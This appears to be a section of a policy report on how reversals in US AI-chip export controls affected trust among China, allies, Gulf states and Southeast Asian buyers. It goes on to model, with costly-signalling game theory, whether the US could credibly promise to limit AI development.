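China's halt on Nvidia H20 orders is poor evidence of how states respond to reversals, because China had other reasons to refuse what looked like a profitable offer. Lutnick had told the Chinese government that Washington wanted to make it dependent, which would have been a reason for caution even if American policy had never changed. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* reports that China had already been trying to move away from foreign chips for several years and that the remarks intensified the effort.

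The H200 is a better test because it is a much stronger chip. After President Trump approved sales in December 2025, Beijing required its main planning agency to approve every purchase. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments were still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The US had licensed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 chips each, and each received about 10,000 that summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

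By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales. Its licensed sales to China for the quarter were US$2.4 billion, and the chips would be worth about US$7 billion even at the price of the much weaker graphics cards that Chinese companies were ordering at the time.

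Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about US$900,000). AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the weaker cards that US rules allow, at a list price of over US$35 billion. Any distrust therefore came much more from the Chinese government than from the companies.

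If Beijing had feared only another American cut-off, it should have stockpiled chips, the opposite of what it did. Washington can stop future shipments, but it can't take back chips already running in China, so a buyer that expects the supply to end has good reason to stock up first.

Distrust also gives China a longer-term reason to limit its purchases of American chips. Every H200 in a Chinese data centre encourages developers to write more software for Nvidia's chips and reduces demand for Huawei's, so the next cut-off would hurt more. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model of coercion, a government bans a better foreign product to preserve its domestic alternative. China's reported policy fits an effort to build up such a fallback. Officials reportedly let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted them to use domestic processors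 for running models.

China may favor domestic chips simply because it wants its own chip industry. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and put another 344 billion yuan into a third round in May 2024, a year before Washington first reversed a chip control. By then, the October 2022 controls had already convinced Beijing that the United States would cut off supply, so the H20 ban and its removal probably did little to change Chinese officials' views. The reversals probably did make it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200, since nobody could promise that sales would still be allowed after the next dispute. But even with ten years of guaranteed supply, Beijing would probably still have reserved part of the market for Huawei.

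Once domestic chipmakers have customers, a later American concession may not win them back. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who expects Nvidia to face tougher competition in China even if Washington eases its controls, because developers will have adapted their software to Chinese chips. The article appeared in a state-owned newspaper, which has an interest in promoting this view, but adapting software does take effort, whether developers are moving to Chinese chips or back to Nvidia's.

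China's official statements seldom complain that American policy is erratic. In June 2026, after BIS confirmed that its controls covered Chinese-owned buyers abroad, the commerce ministry objected to the controls themselves. It accused the United States of abusing export controls and asked it to "correct its wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

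China's reaction to the remote-access rule of November 2026 went further. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both ministries came close to accusing the United States of a breach, although neither identified a term it had broken. A week later Beijing extended the pause on its own mineral controls, so it evidently still thought the truce was worth keeping.

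### The suppliers that Washington asked for help

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have a different reason to be upset. The United States asked them to give up sales to China, then allowed American companies to sell more there.

The Netherlands widened its controls on chipmaking equipment in April 2025 to cover more measuring and inspection tools, and neither it nor Japan dropped its restrictions in response to the H20 deal that summer. Chatham House's forecast that Washington would struggle to make similar demands of its allies therefore did not come true quickly. A few days after Trump announced the H200 sales, Japan and South Korea signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain. Signing a declaration is easy, but neither government used the occasion to show displeasure.

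The Netherlands and Japan may not have needed to trust Washington to keep their controls. Both justified the restrictions on grounds of their own security, and Chinese factories with better tools would compete with Japanese ones regardless of what Nvidia sold. Japan also announced a 10 trillion yen programme for chips and AI in November 2024, before any of the reversals, though some people were already planning for a turbulent Trump presidency.

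A reversal affected the Dutch more directly through Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen with a Chinese owner. The owner was on the US Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would have extended American restrictions to Nexperia. Court filings later showed that US officials had told Dutch officials in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. At the end of September, within about a day of the rule's publication, the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in Europe began to run short of simple chips.

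Washington then suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of its truce with Beijing, and the Dutch suspended their own order on 19 November. The Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, insisted that he had acted because of mismanagement at Nexperia, not American pressure. If he was right, Washington did not abandon an ally that had acted on its behalf. But officials in other allied countries could still reasonably notice that China retaliated against the Netherlands and that Washington then gave up the rule in its own deal with Beijing.

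BIS ended the standing authorisations for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. South Korea's trade ministry responded mildly, saying it had stressed to Washington how much the plants mattered to the world's chip supply and would keep negotiating to limit the damage. Both companies received annual licences in December. Taiwan's TSMC lost the standing authorisation for its Nanjing plant and also received an annual licence.

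South Korea hedged a little against dependence on American chips but continued to buy them in large numbers. On 31 October 2025, two months after BIS announced the change, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies including Samsung, SK and Hyundai. The government also planned to spend about 10 trillion won on AI in 2026 and to support local designers of AI chips such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI.

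South Korea asked for guarantees in the same months, but about tariffs. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it intended to give South Korean chips terms no worse than any it might later offer a comparable competitor. A wary partner would want such a clause, but the wariness could easily have had causes other than the chip reversals. The two governments were arguing over a US$350 billion investment package, and American immigration officers had arrested hundreds of South Korean workers at a battery plant in Georgia that September.

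South Korean companies also gained from some of the reversals. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory for AI processors, so more Nvidia sales to China could mean more sales for them. An ally whose companies profit from looser export controls is unlikely to call the change a betrayal.

Taiwan has even less room to object, because it relies on the United States for its defence. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, a month before Washington agreed to license the H20. When BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. When Washington can compel a supplier to cooperate, the supplier's cooperation is weak evidence that it trusts the United States.

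### Gulf money, European plans and Indian subsidies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia benefited from the first reversal, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped their chip imports, but delivery has been slow. Six months after the Abu Dhabi campus was announced, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The preliminary understanding with the Emirates had included a figure of 500,000 chips a year.

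Humain and G42 both responded by committing themselves further. Humain's chief executive said that it would not buy Huawei equipment. G42 had already removed Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, steps it could not easily undo. Emirati investors have also promised large sums for data centres in the United States. Those investments might protect Abu Dhabi's access to chips, because an American administration that cut it off would risk losing projects at home. They might equally be a condition of getting that access in the first place.

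G42 and Humain have looked for suppliers besides Nvidia, including AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras. That protects them against high prices and delays at Nvidia, but these suppliers are all American too, so a single BIS rule could stop all of them from shipping. Diversifying among them is therefore no evidence that the Gulf states fear a reversal.

The Diffusion Rule put 17 of the EU's 27 member states in the restricted middle tier and left the other ten free to buy chips. On the day it was published, two European commissioners objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The United States withdrew the rule four months later. In August 2025, the EU said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least US$40 billion of American AI chips and would work towards American-style security requirements to keep technology from leaking.

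Europe also has sovereign-compute plans, but they put far more money into data centres than into chip design. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A month later a European consortium began a €240 million project to design its own processors. Europeans would own the gigafactories, but for the foreseeable future they would have to fill them mostly with American chips.

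Both announcements came after the Diffusion Rule and before its withdrawal, so the tiers may have encouraged them. Europe's leaders also had many other reasons to want less dependence on the United States, including tariffs and doubts about its commitment to Ukraine. The budgets do not separate spending prompted by chip policy from spending prompted by these other concerns.

India was also in the middle tier. In March 2024, its government approved about ₹10,372 crore (US$1.25 billion) for its main compute programme, the IndiaAI Mission, partly to give researchers and start-ups subsidised access to AI chips. Officials have since talked of an Indian-designed AI processor within a few years. But in February 2026, India and the United States announced that they would increase trade in technology products, including data-centre processors. India's policy appears to have changed little since the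 reversals, except that it involves more American chips.

### After the rule of November 2026

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have had less than three weeks to respond to the new licence requirement they face. Their first reactions are mostly about how to keep receiving chips.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the government could facilitate US checks on companies there, as it had when BIS officials visited Megaspeed in June 2025. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, suggests that Wong could sound calm because only about 1% of the chips were used in Singapore, although the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue on paper. Most of the rest never entered the country.

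Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and discussed consistent and clear rules with Kessler, which is the closest any of the five governments has come to asking for a stronger guarantee. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Teo also played down any damage to relations, saying it was useful to look at the whole relationship and "not just one part of it, at one point in time". Her argument is consistent with Downs and Jones, who expect states to keep separate reputations for separate kinds of promise. Singapore's home affairs ministry was blunter about another matter, complaining that US investigators had done little to help with its own cases despite repeated requests.

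On 12 November, before the rule appeared and while Megaspeed was in the news, Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). After the rule appeared, he asked Washington to clarify the licensing terms and how they applied to services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, Malaysian authorities told data centres to stop hosting or serving them.

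Malaysia's experience in May 2025 helps explain this caution. A deputy minister announced a national AI project running on Huawei chips, a week after BIS had warned against using them anywhere in the world. The government distanced itself from the project within about a day. Malaysia had learned that even trying an alternative publicly could endanger its supply of Nvidia chips. Two months later, it began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. A government in that position could comply with all of Washington's requests even if it deeply distrusted Washington.

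Malaysia's refusal to shut out Chinese companies is the main exception. Prime Minister Anwar says he told Trump at a summit in Manila that Malaysia would not shut them out. The refusal preserves a valuable second source of investment. In the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa, the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each invested around RM38 billion. But Malaysia has avoided choosing between Washington and Beijing for decades, so its refusal would be unsurprising even if chip policy had never changed.

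Investors reacted faster than ministers. Shares in MN Holdings, which builds infrastructure for Malaysian data centres, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Shareholders expected fewer projects under the new rule, and they may also have become more worried about what the next rule would be. It is impossible to tell from the share price alone how much each contributed to the fall.

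It is also hard to judge how much business is at risk. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of South-East Asian capacity at between 32% and 63%, so the rule could threaten anything from a minority of the industry to most of it.

Thailand's central bank expected the US curbs to have only a limited effect, subject to conditions (Thailand Business News, *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs*, 2026). Thai operators may be more concerned, because the exemption for US-headquartered companies could give American cloud providers an advantage over them (The Nation Thailand, *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026). Indonesia is similarly exposed. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell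 chips through an Indonesian telecoms operator, which broke no US rule at the time.

If South-East Asian operators lose customers to American ones, the region will depend more on the United States and have more reason to resent it.

Brazil seems to have been the most surprised. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS never explained why Brazil was on the list, and suggests that the most likely reason is a TikTok-linked data centre under construction at the port of Pecém. The Brazilian government said only that it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

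Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, warns that the US licence requirement could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy, as well as private data centres that qualify for a tax incentive. The supercomputer is central to a R$23 billion national AI plan from 2024 that aims for technological independence, but buying the machine may now require an American licence.

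### Buying without trusting

The best evidence against a loss of trust is that customers worldwide keep buying Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in a year to US$107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tao and Chi. Licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of it. But much of the rest comes from American cloud companies, so the total is a poor guide to what foreign governments think.

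South-East Asia attracted more than US$55 billion of investment in 2025, when five of the seven reversals occurred. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* found that some businesses were holding back because a future rule might strand their investments, while others were rushing to build and earn some money before US policy changed again. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said that existing business was mostly continuing as normal but that the uncertainty affected plans. A company choosing a country for its next data centre could not tell whether the US would embargo that country within a year.

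Both reactions can come from expecting tighter rules. Chips that arrive before a tighter rule have usually stayed in use after it, so an investor who expects one has a reason to order early. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian found that importers who feared a tariff did the same. Distrust could therefore explain part of the boom in Johor. The remote-access rule makes ordering early less useful, because it applies to data centres that are already serving Chinese customers. More such rules may follow, since Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that members of Congress want to add more export controls to the annual defence bill.

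Most buyers have no practical alternative to American chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden White House, told Tom's Hardware that the alternative to American AI chips is "no AI chips". Nvidia alone has 81% of the market for data-centre chips by revenue, and Chinese manufacturers struggle to meet demand even in China.

A small change to the earlier learning model shows how much this matters. Keep the same gain and loss, G = 2 and L = 6, and let p again be the buyer's estimate of the chance that the supplier keeps its promise. But suppose that hedging is no longer free and means doing without advanced chips, at a cost of F. Relying on the supplier is better as long as

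pG − (1 − p)L ≥ −F, which means p ≥ (L − F) / (G + L).

| Cost of doing without, F | Lowest p at which the buyer still relies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 |

When F is 4, a buyer that expects Washington to break its promise two times out of three places the same order as one that trusts it completely. The order therefore shows that the buyer is dependent, but on trust it shows only that the buyer's level is above a low minimum.

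Distrust of this kind can stay hidden for years and then appear quickly. A buyer with p = 0.4 keeps buying as long as F is above 2.8. If a Chinese or European chip became good enough to push F below that, the buyer would leave, even if Washington had done nothing new that year. Continued sales and the absence of a boycott in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the reversals did no harm.

As with alliances and sovereign debt, distrust should show more clearly in the terms of a purchase than in its size. A wary buyer can ask the seller to bear the risk of a new export rule, and a wary lender can demand a higher return. The Johor property consultant's remark that capital had become "more selective" is an early sign of this, but it is only one person's view. Lenders' interest rates and contract clauses would be far better evidence, but most are private.

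The table lists the main responses, the reasons governments gave for them, and possible explanations that don't involve a loss of trust.

| State | Action | Stated reason | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Discouraged H20 purchases in 2025 and limited H200 imports in 2026 | Security | Industrial policy since 2014, the 2022 controls and Lutnick's remarks |
| China | Threatened countermeasures over the November 2026 rule | Departure from the presidents' consensus | Opposition to any tighter control |
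| Netherlands | Kept its equipment controls, took powers over Nexperia and then suspended them | National security, mismanagement at the company | American pressure, Chinese retaliation |
| Japan | Kept its equipment controls and funded its own chip industry | National and economic security | Competition with China, plans from 2024 |
| South Korea | Accepted annual licences, ordered 260,000 Nvidia chips, funded local designers | Stable supply, national AI capacity | Dependence on the US, industrial policy |
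| Taiwan | Restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC | National security | Reliance on American defence |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Bought from several American suppliers and gave up Chinese ones | Ambition to become AI centres | US licence conditions, price and delivery times |
| European Union | Planned gigafactories and US$40 billion of American chip purchases | Technological sovereignty, trade with the US | Tariffs, wider doubts about the US |
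| India | Subsidised access to compute and agreed to more technology trade with the US | Domestic AI development | Programme from 2024 |
| Singapore | Offered to facilitate US checks and sought "trusted access" | Reputation as a business hub | Little local use of the chips |
| Malaysia | Told operators to comply but refused to exclude Chinese investors | Need for American investment, openness to all investors | Long-standing non-alignment |
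| Thailand | Central bank forecast a limited effect | Its economic assessment | Too early to measure |
| Brazil | Began assessing the impact | Possible harm to national projects | Ordinary response to a new restriction |

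## Do chip reversals make promises to limit AI development harder to believe?

The American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026 and reached several understandings about AI, but none limits how much compute either country may use. Chip policy reversals therefore cannot yet have undermined a working limit on AI development between the two countries. They may still make such a limit harder to negotiate, because each side would have to slow down or open its data centres to inspection before knowing whether the other would keep its word.

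### Three summits and very little in writing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). On the morning of their September talks in Washington, Trump said that "Super Intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that officials from the two countries had just held a dialogue on AI while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

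Two days after those talks, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

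On 20 November Treasury Secretary Bessent described a further understanding, about military AI. In one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

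China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting was more reserved. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI. Official accounts of summits are short, so the omissions don't prove that Xi disagreed, but Beijing has not confirmed in writing everything that Washington has claimed on television.

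| Understanding | Who announced it | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Both governments | Yes, by using it |
| Faster work on military crisis communications, September | Both governments | Partly, from the meetings that follow |
| Trade truce until 10 January 2027 | Both governments | Yes, from tariffs and licensing decisions |
| AI to stay under human control, November | Xi, in China's official account | No, it names no specific act |
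| "Minimum guardrails", November | Trump | No, nobody has defined them |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent | No, neither side has proposed a method |

None of these is a treaty, and either government could drop any of them without asking a legislature. The trade truce is the most concrete, because each side has written its part into its own tariff and export rules. But in September the governments extended it by only two months, which pushed the hardest questions, including technology restrictions, into the next round of talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne reports that a decision on the truce will probably wait until then.

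Britain wants a wider group of countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, beneficial use and independent checks. Britain would pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Independent checks would go further than anything Trump and Xi have announced, but the compact is still only a proposal.

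### Pressure works only if compliance ends it

A state that threatens to punish another for refusing a demand must also give an assurance, which is a promise that compliance will prevent or end the punishment. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply, however severe the threat. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) examine this problem in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*.

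Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable can make the assurance less so. US chip controls are an example. BIS can impose a licence requirement within days and apply it to factories and data centres around the world, which makes for a strong threat. But a Chinese official can see that BIS could just as easily bring a control back after China had complied.

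Suppose Washington offers China advanced chips if China limits the size of its AI training runs and lets inspectors check. Let *a* be the chance that China gets the chips, and keeps getting them, if it accepts the limit, and *b* the chance that it gets them anyway. If the chips are worth R to China and the limit costs it C, accepting is worthwhile only if

(a − b)R ≥ C.

Suppose, for illustration, that R = 10, C = 4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. Accepting the limit then brings China extra chips with an expected value of 8, twice what the limit costs. If China comes to expect that the controls will return after it complies, a might fall to 0.4, and the extra chips would be worth only 3, less than the limit costs. Their value would also fall to 3 if a stayed at 0.9 but b rose to 0.6 because Washington looked likely to lift the controls anyway.

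The chip record probably did more to raise b. When Washington opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it did not ask China to limit its AI development in return. It had earlier lifted the software controls and suspended the Affiliates Rule in deals involving rare earths. Those deals may have raised a slightly, since Washington delivered what it had offered. But they taught Beijing that it could win relief by supplying magnets and minerals, which are much easier to give up than a lead in AI.

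The remote-access rule of November 2026 is more relevant to a. China's commerce ministry complained that the rule departed from the presidents' consensus, so at least in public it treated the rule as pressure that had returned during a period of good behaviour. But China had not accepted any limit on AI in exchange for access to foreign data centres, so the rule is weak evidence of how Washington would treat China if it had.

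An offer of H200s would probably fail even if Beijing trusted Washington completely. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the chips because China was building up its own chip industry. If the chips are worth only 3 to Beijing, they cannot make up for a loss of 4 at any level of trust. Washington would have to offer something more valuable, such as stronger chips, and the United States would then lose more if China cheated.

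American officials also have doubts about whether China keeps its commitments. In September Bessent said that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, and US officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short. Opponents of an AI limit in Washington could cite those shortfalls, much as opponents in Beijing could cite the chip rules.

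### Four ways to make a promise costly

Words alone do little to reassure other states, because a government that means to break a promise can make it as easily as one that means to keep it. Game theorists therefore study costly signals, which are actions costly enough to help the other side judge whether a promise is sincere. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes four by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

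| Signal | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | A president makes a public pledge and would lose support by breaking it |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | The government pays for research on making AI systems obey published rules |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | The government funds a permanent office to receive foreign inspectors |
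| Reducible cost | At once, with some of it recoverable | Yes | The government hands over a deposit that it gets back by keeping its promise |

Quek's examples concern a state that wants to look ready to fight. Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they are expensive to build but save lives if war comes. A state that wants to look peaceful needs the opposite arrangement, in which it recovers its money by holding back.

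Chip reversals matter most for tied-hands signals, which work only if someone punishes the government for changing course. Washington has reversed seven chip policies, and buyers have kept ordering American chips. An observer could reasonably conclude that the penalty for reversing a chip rule is small. The penalty for breaking an AI limit might be much larger, since China could respond by dropping its own limit, while a Malaysian data-centre owner has no comparable response to a chip reversal.

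### Why a restrained government cannot easily prove it

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these signals to the most extreme version of the problem, in which the United States is about to develop AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks. Rivals fear that it will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. If they expect the United States to use that advantage to end their independence, they may attack before it arrives. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is certain or even possible, but a rival might start a war over the possibility alone.

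They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten other states' survival, even with the power to do so. Under such a promise, the United States would go on developing AI. A promise to cap training runs is more ambitious in one respect, because it limits what a state builds as well as what it does. It might also be easier to check, since inspectors can look for large data centres but can't observe intentions.

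Their **power-shift problem** is that a signal has to stay credible in a future where the United States is far stronger. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but that threat may not work on a country that no longer needs their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the United States gained from it.

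The appendices model this as a game with three steps. First, the United States learns whether it is "restrained" or "aggressive", which its rival cannot see, and chooses the size of a costly signal, m. The rival then either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If it does, the rival loses V<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than c, while an aggressive United States gains V<sub>D</sub> and a restrained one gains nothing.

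Let c = 2, V<sub>D</sub> = 6 and V<sub>B</sub> = 10. With tied hands, a United States that exploits its advantage pays m. One might hope for a signal that only a restrained government would send, so that the rival could tell the two apart. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. Patell and Guest prove that the basic game has none:

- If m is 3, an aggressive government that sends the signal avoids war, exploits its advantage and ends up with 6 − 3 = 3. Without the signal it faces a war and gets −2.
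- If m is 7, exploiting is no longer worthwhile, but an aggressive government still sends the signal. It avoids the war, leaves the advantage unused and gets 0, which also beats −2.

The aggressive government copies the restrained one whatever the size of m. Sunk costs work even less well. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 2 to avoid the war, because it would lose 2 in the war. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 8, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance to gain 6. An aggressive government will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one is willing to accept. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

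However, the rival may not need to know which kind of government it faces. When m is at least 6, neither kind gains by exploiting its advantage, so the rival can safely wait. Patell and Guest show that a large enough reducible cost has the same effect. An agreement to limit AI could therefore work between governments that think very badly of each other, if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. The difficulty is finding a penalty that would still exceed the gain from breaking the agreement after the power shift.

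They do find a separating equilibrium in a modified game, where an aggressive government also worries about the risk of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival would then catch up. If it values that risk at r, it refuses the tied-hands signal when r is at least c and m is at least V<sub>D</sub> + c. In the example, these thresholds are 2 and 8. This gives little comfort to the rival, which learns that the government is aggressive only because that government prefers an immediate war to being bound by the promise.

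These results assume a rival with few doubts about American power. In reality, Beijing may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one against China. In the example, a rival should wait if it puts the overall danger at 20% or less, since a 20% chance of losing 10 is no worse than a certain loss of 2. If it thought each of these three conditions had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the danger would be 12.5%, and it should wait even without a signal. Patell and Guest are therefore more hopeful about reassurance under realistic uncertainty, when a modest signal could keep a worried rival's estimate of the danger below the threshold.

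### When the government's intentions change

Patell and Guest's **type-shift problem** is that a government may be sincere when it makes a promise and aggressive by the time it gains the power to break it. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may change their aims as domination starts to look achievable. Investors face the same problem in Phelan's model of changing governments, but a rival state has more to lose than an investor.

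In the formal version, a restrained government turns aggressive with probability p before its advantage arrives. Even if the signal has convinced the rival that the government is restrained today, waiting now costs the rival pV<sub>B</sub> on average, so it holds back only if

p ≤ c / V<sub>B</sub>.

With the earlier numbers, the limit is again 0.2. If the government had a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the rival could accept a wait of four years but not five. At 10% a year, it could accept only two years. Patell and Guest point out that reassurance doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up, so a promise that reassures it for four years might be enough to prevent a war.

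Patell and Guest introduce the shift into the tied-hands game, in which both kinds of government hold back because the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain. A government that turned aggressive would face the same penalty and should hold back too. Their condition therefore applies only when the penalty is too small to restrain the new government, for instance because a later president values domination at 9 when the agreement's designers had allowed for 6. The type shift does most harm to promises that depend on the character of the people in office, and least to those that carry a heavy penalty for any government that breaks them.

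Chip reversals could affect a rival's estimate of p. A Chinese official who sees them as a sign of unstable aims has reason to expect more changes, both at the next election and before it, because the Trump administration reversed its own decisions as well as its predecessors'.

But the record gives little evidence about a change towards aggression, the only kind that matters in the model. Five of the seven reversals loosened controls. Some of the reversals may not reflect a change of type at all. A government that always takes the best deal on offer would have restricted design software in May 2025 and then dropped the restriction when China offered magnets, without its aims changing. Beijing could find such a government quite predictable but would still have reason to worry about an AI limit, because a decisive advantage might one day be the best deal on offer. That worry comes from the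 power shift rather than from unstable intentions.

Volatility can also reassure a rival that already expects the worst. Suppose a restrained government and an aggressive one each have a 15% chance of changing into the other before the advantage arrives. For a rival that was 90% sure it faced a restrained government, the chance of facing an aggressive one would rise from 10% to 22%, just past the limit of 20%. For a rival that was 90% sure it faced an aggressive government, that chance would fall from 90% to 78%. Unstable policy therefore damages the credibility of a trusted government much more than that of a distrusted one, and Beijing had little trust in Washington to begin with.

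Trump's assurances depend heavily on who is in office. In Shenzhen he told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. An AI limit would have to outlast him to be of much use, so personal warmth between the two leaders does almost nothing to solve the problem of type shift.

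Patell and Guest suggest ways for the United States to make restraint depend less on individuals. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, or shorten the time they can keep covert action secret from most of its members. The Defense Department could adopt a policy against first strikes with AI-derived weapons.

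A later government could undo some of these measures much more easily than others. A president can replace a policy memorandum about as quickly as BIS can replace a chip rule, while repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress. A rival that had watched the chip reversals should therefore have little confidence in the memorandum. Patell and Guest also describe "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack difficult or impossible, for example by ensuring that American AI systems reliably refused to help with one. Such a guarantee would bind aggressive successors too, but developers can't yet make AI systems refuse that reliably. The rival would also have to be confident that the United States had no hidden systems without the safeguard, and that today's systems would not help to build unrestricted ones.

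### Does distrust of chip policy carry over to AI limits?

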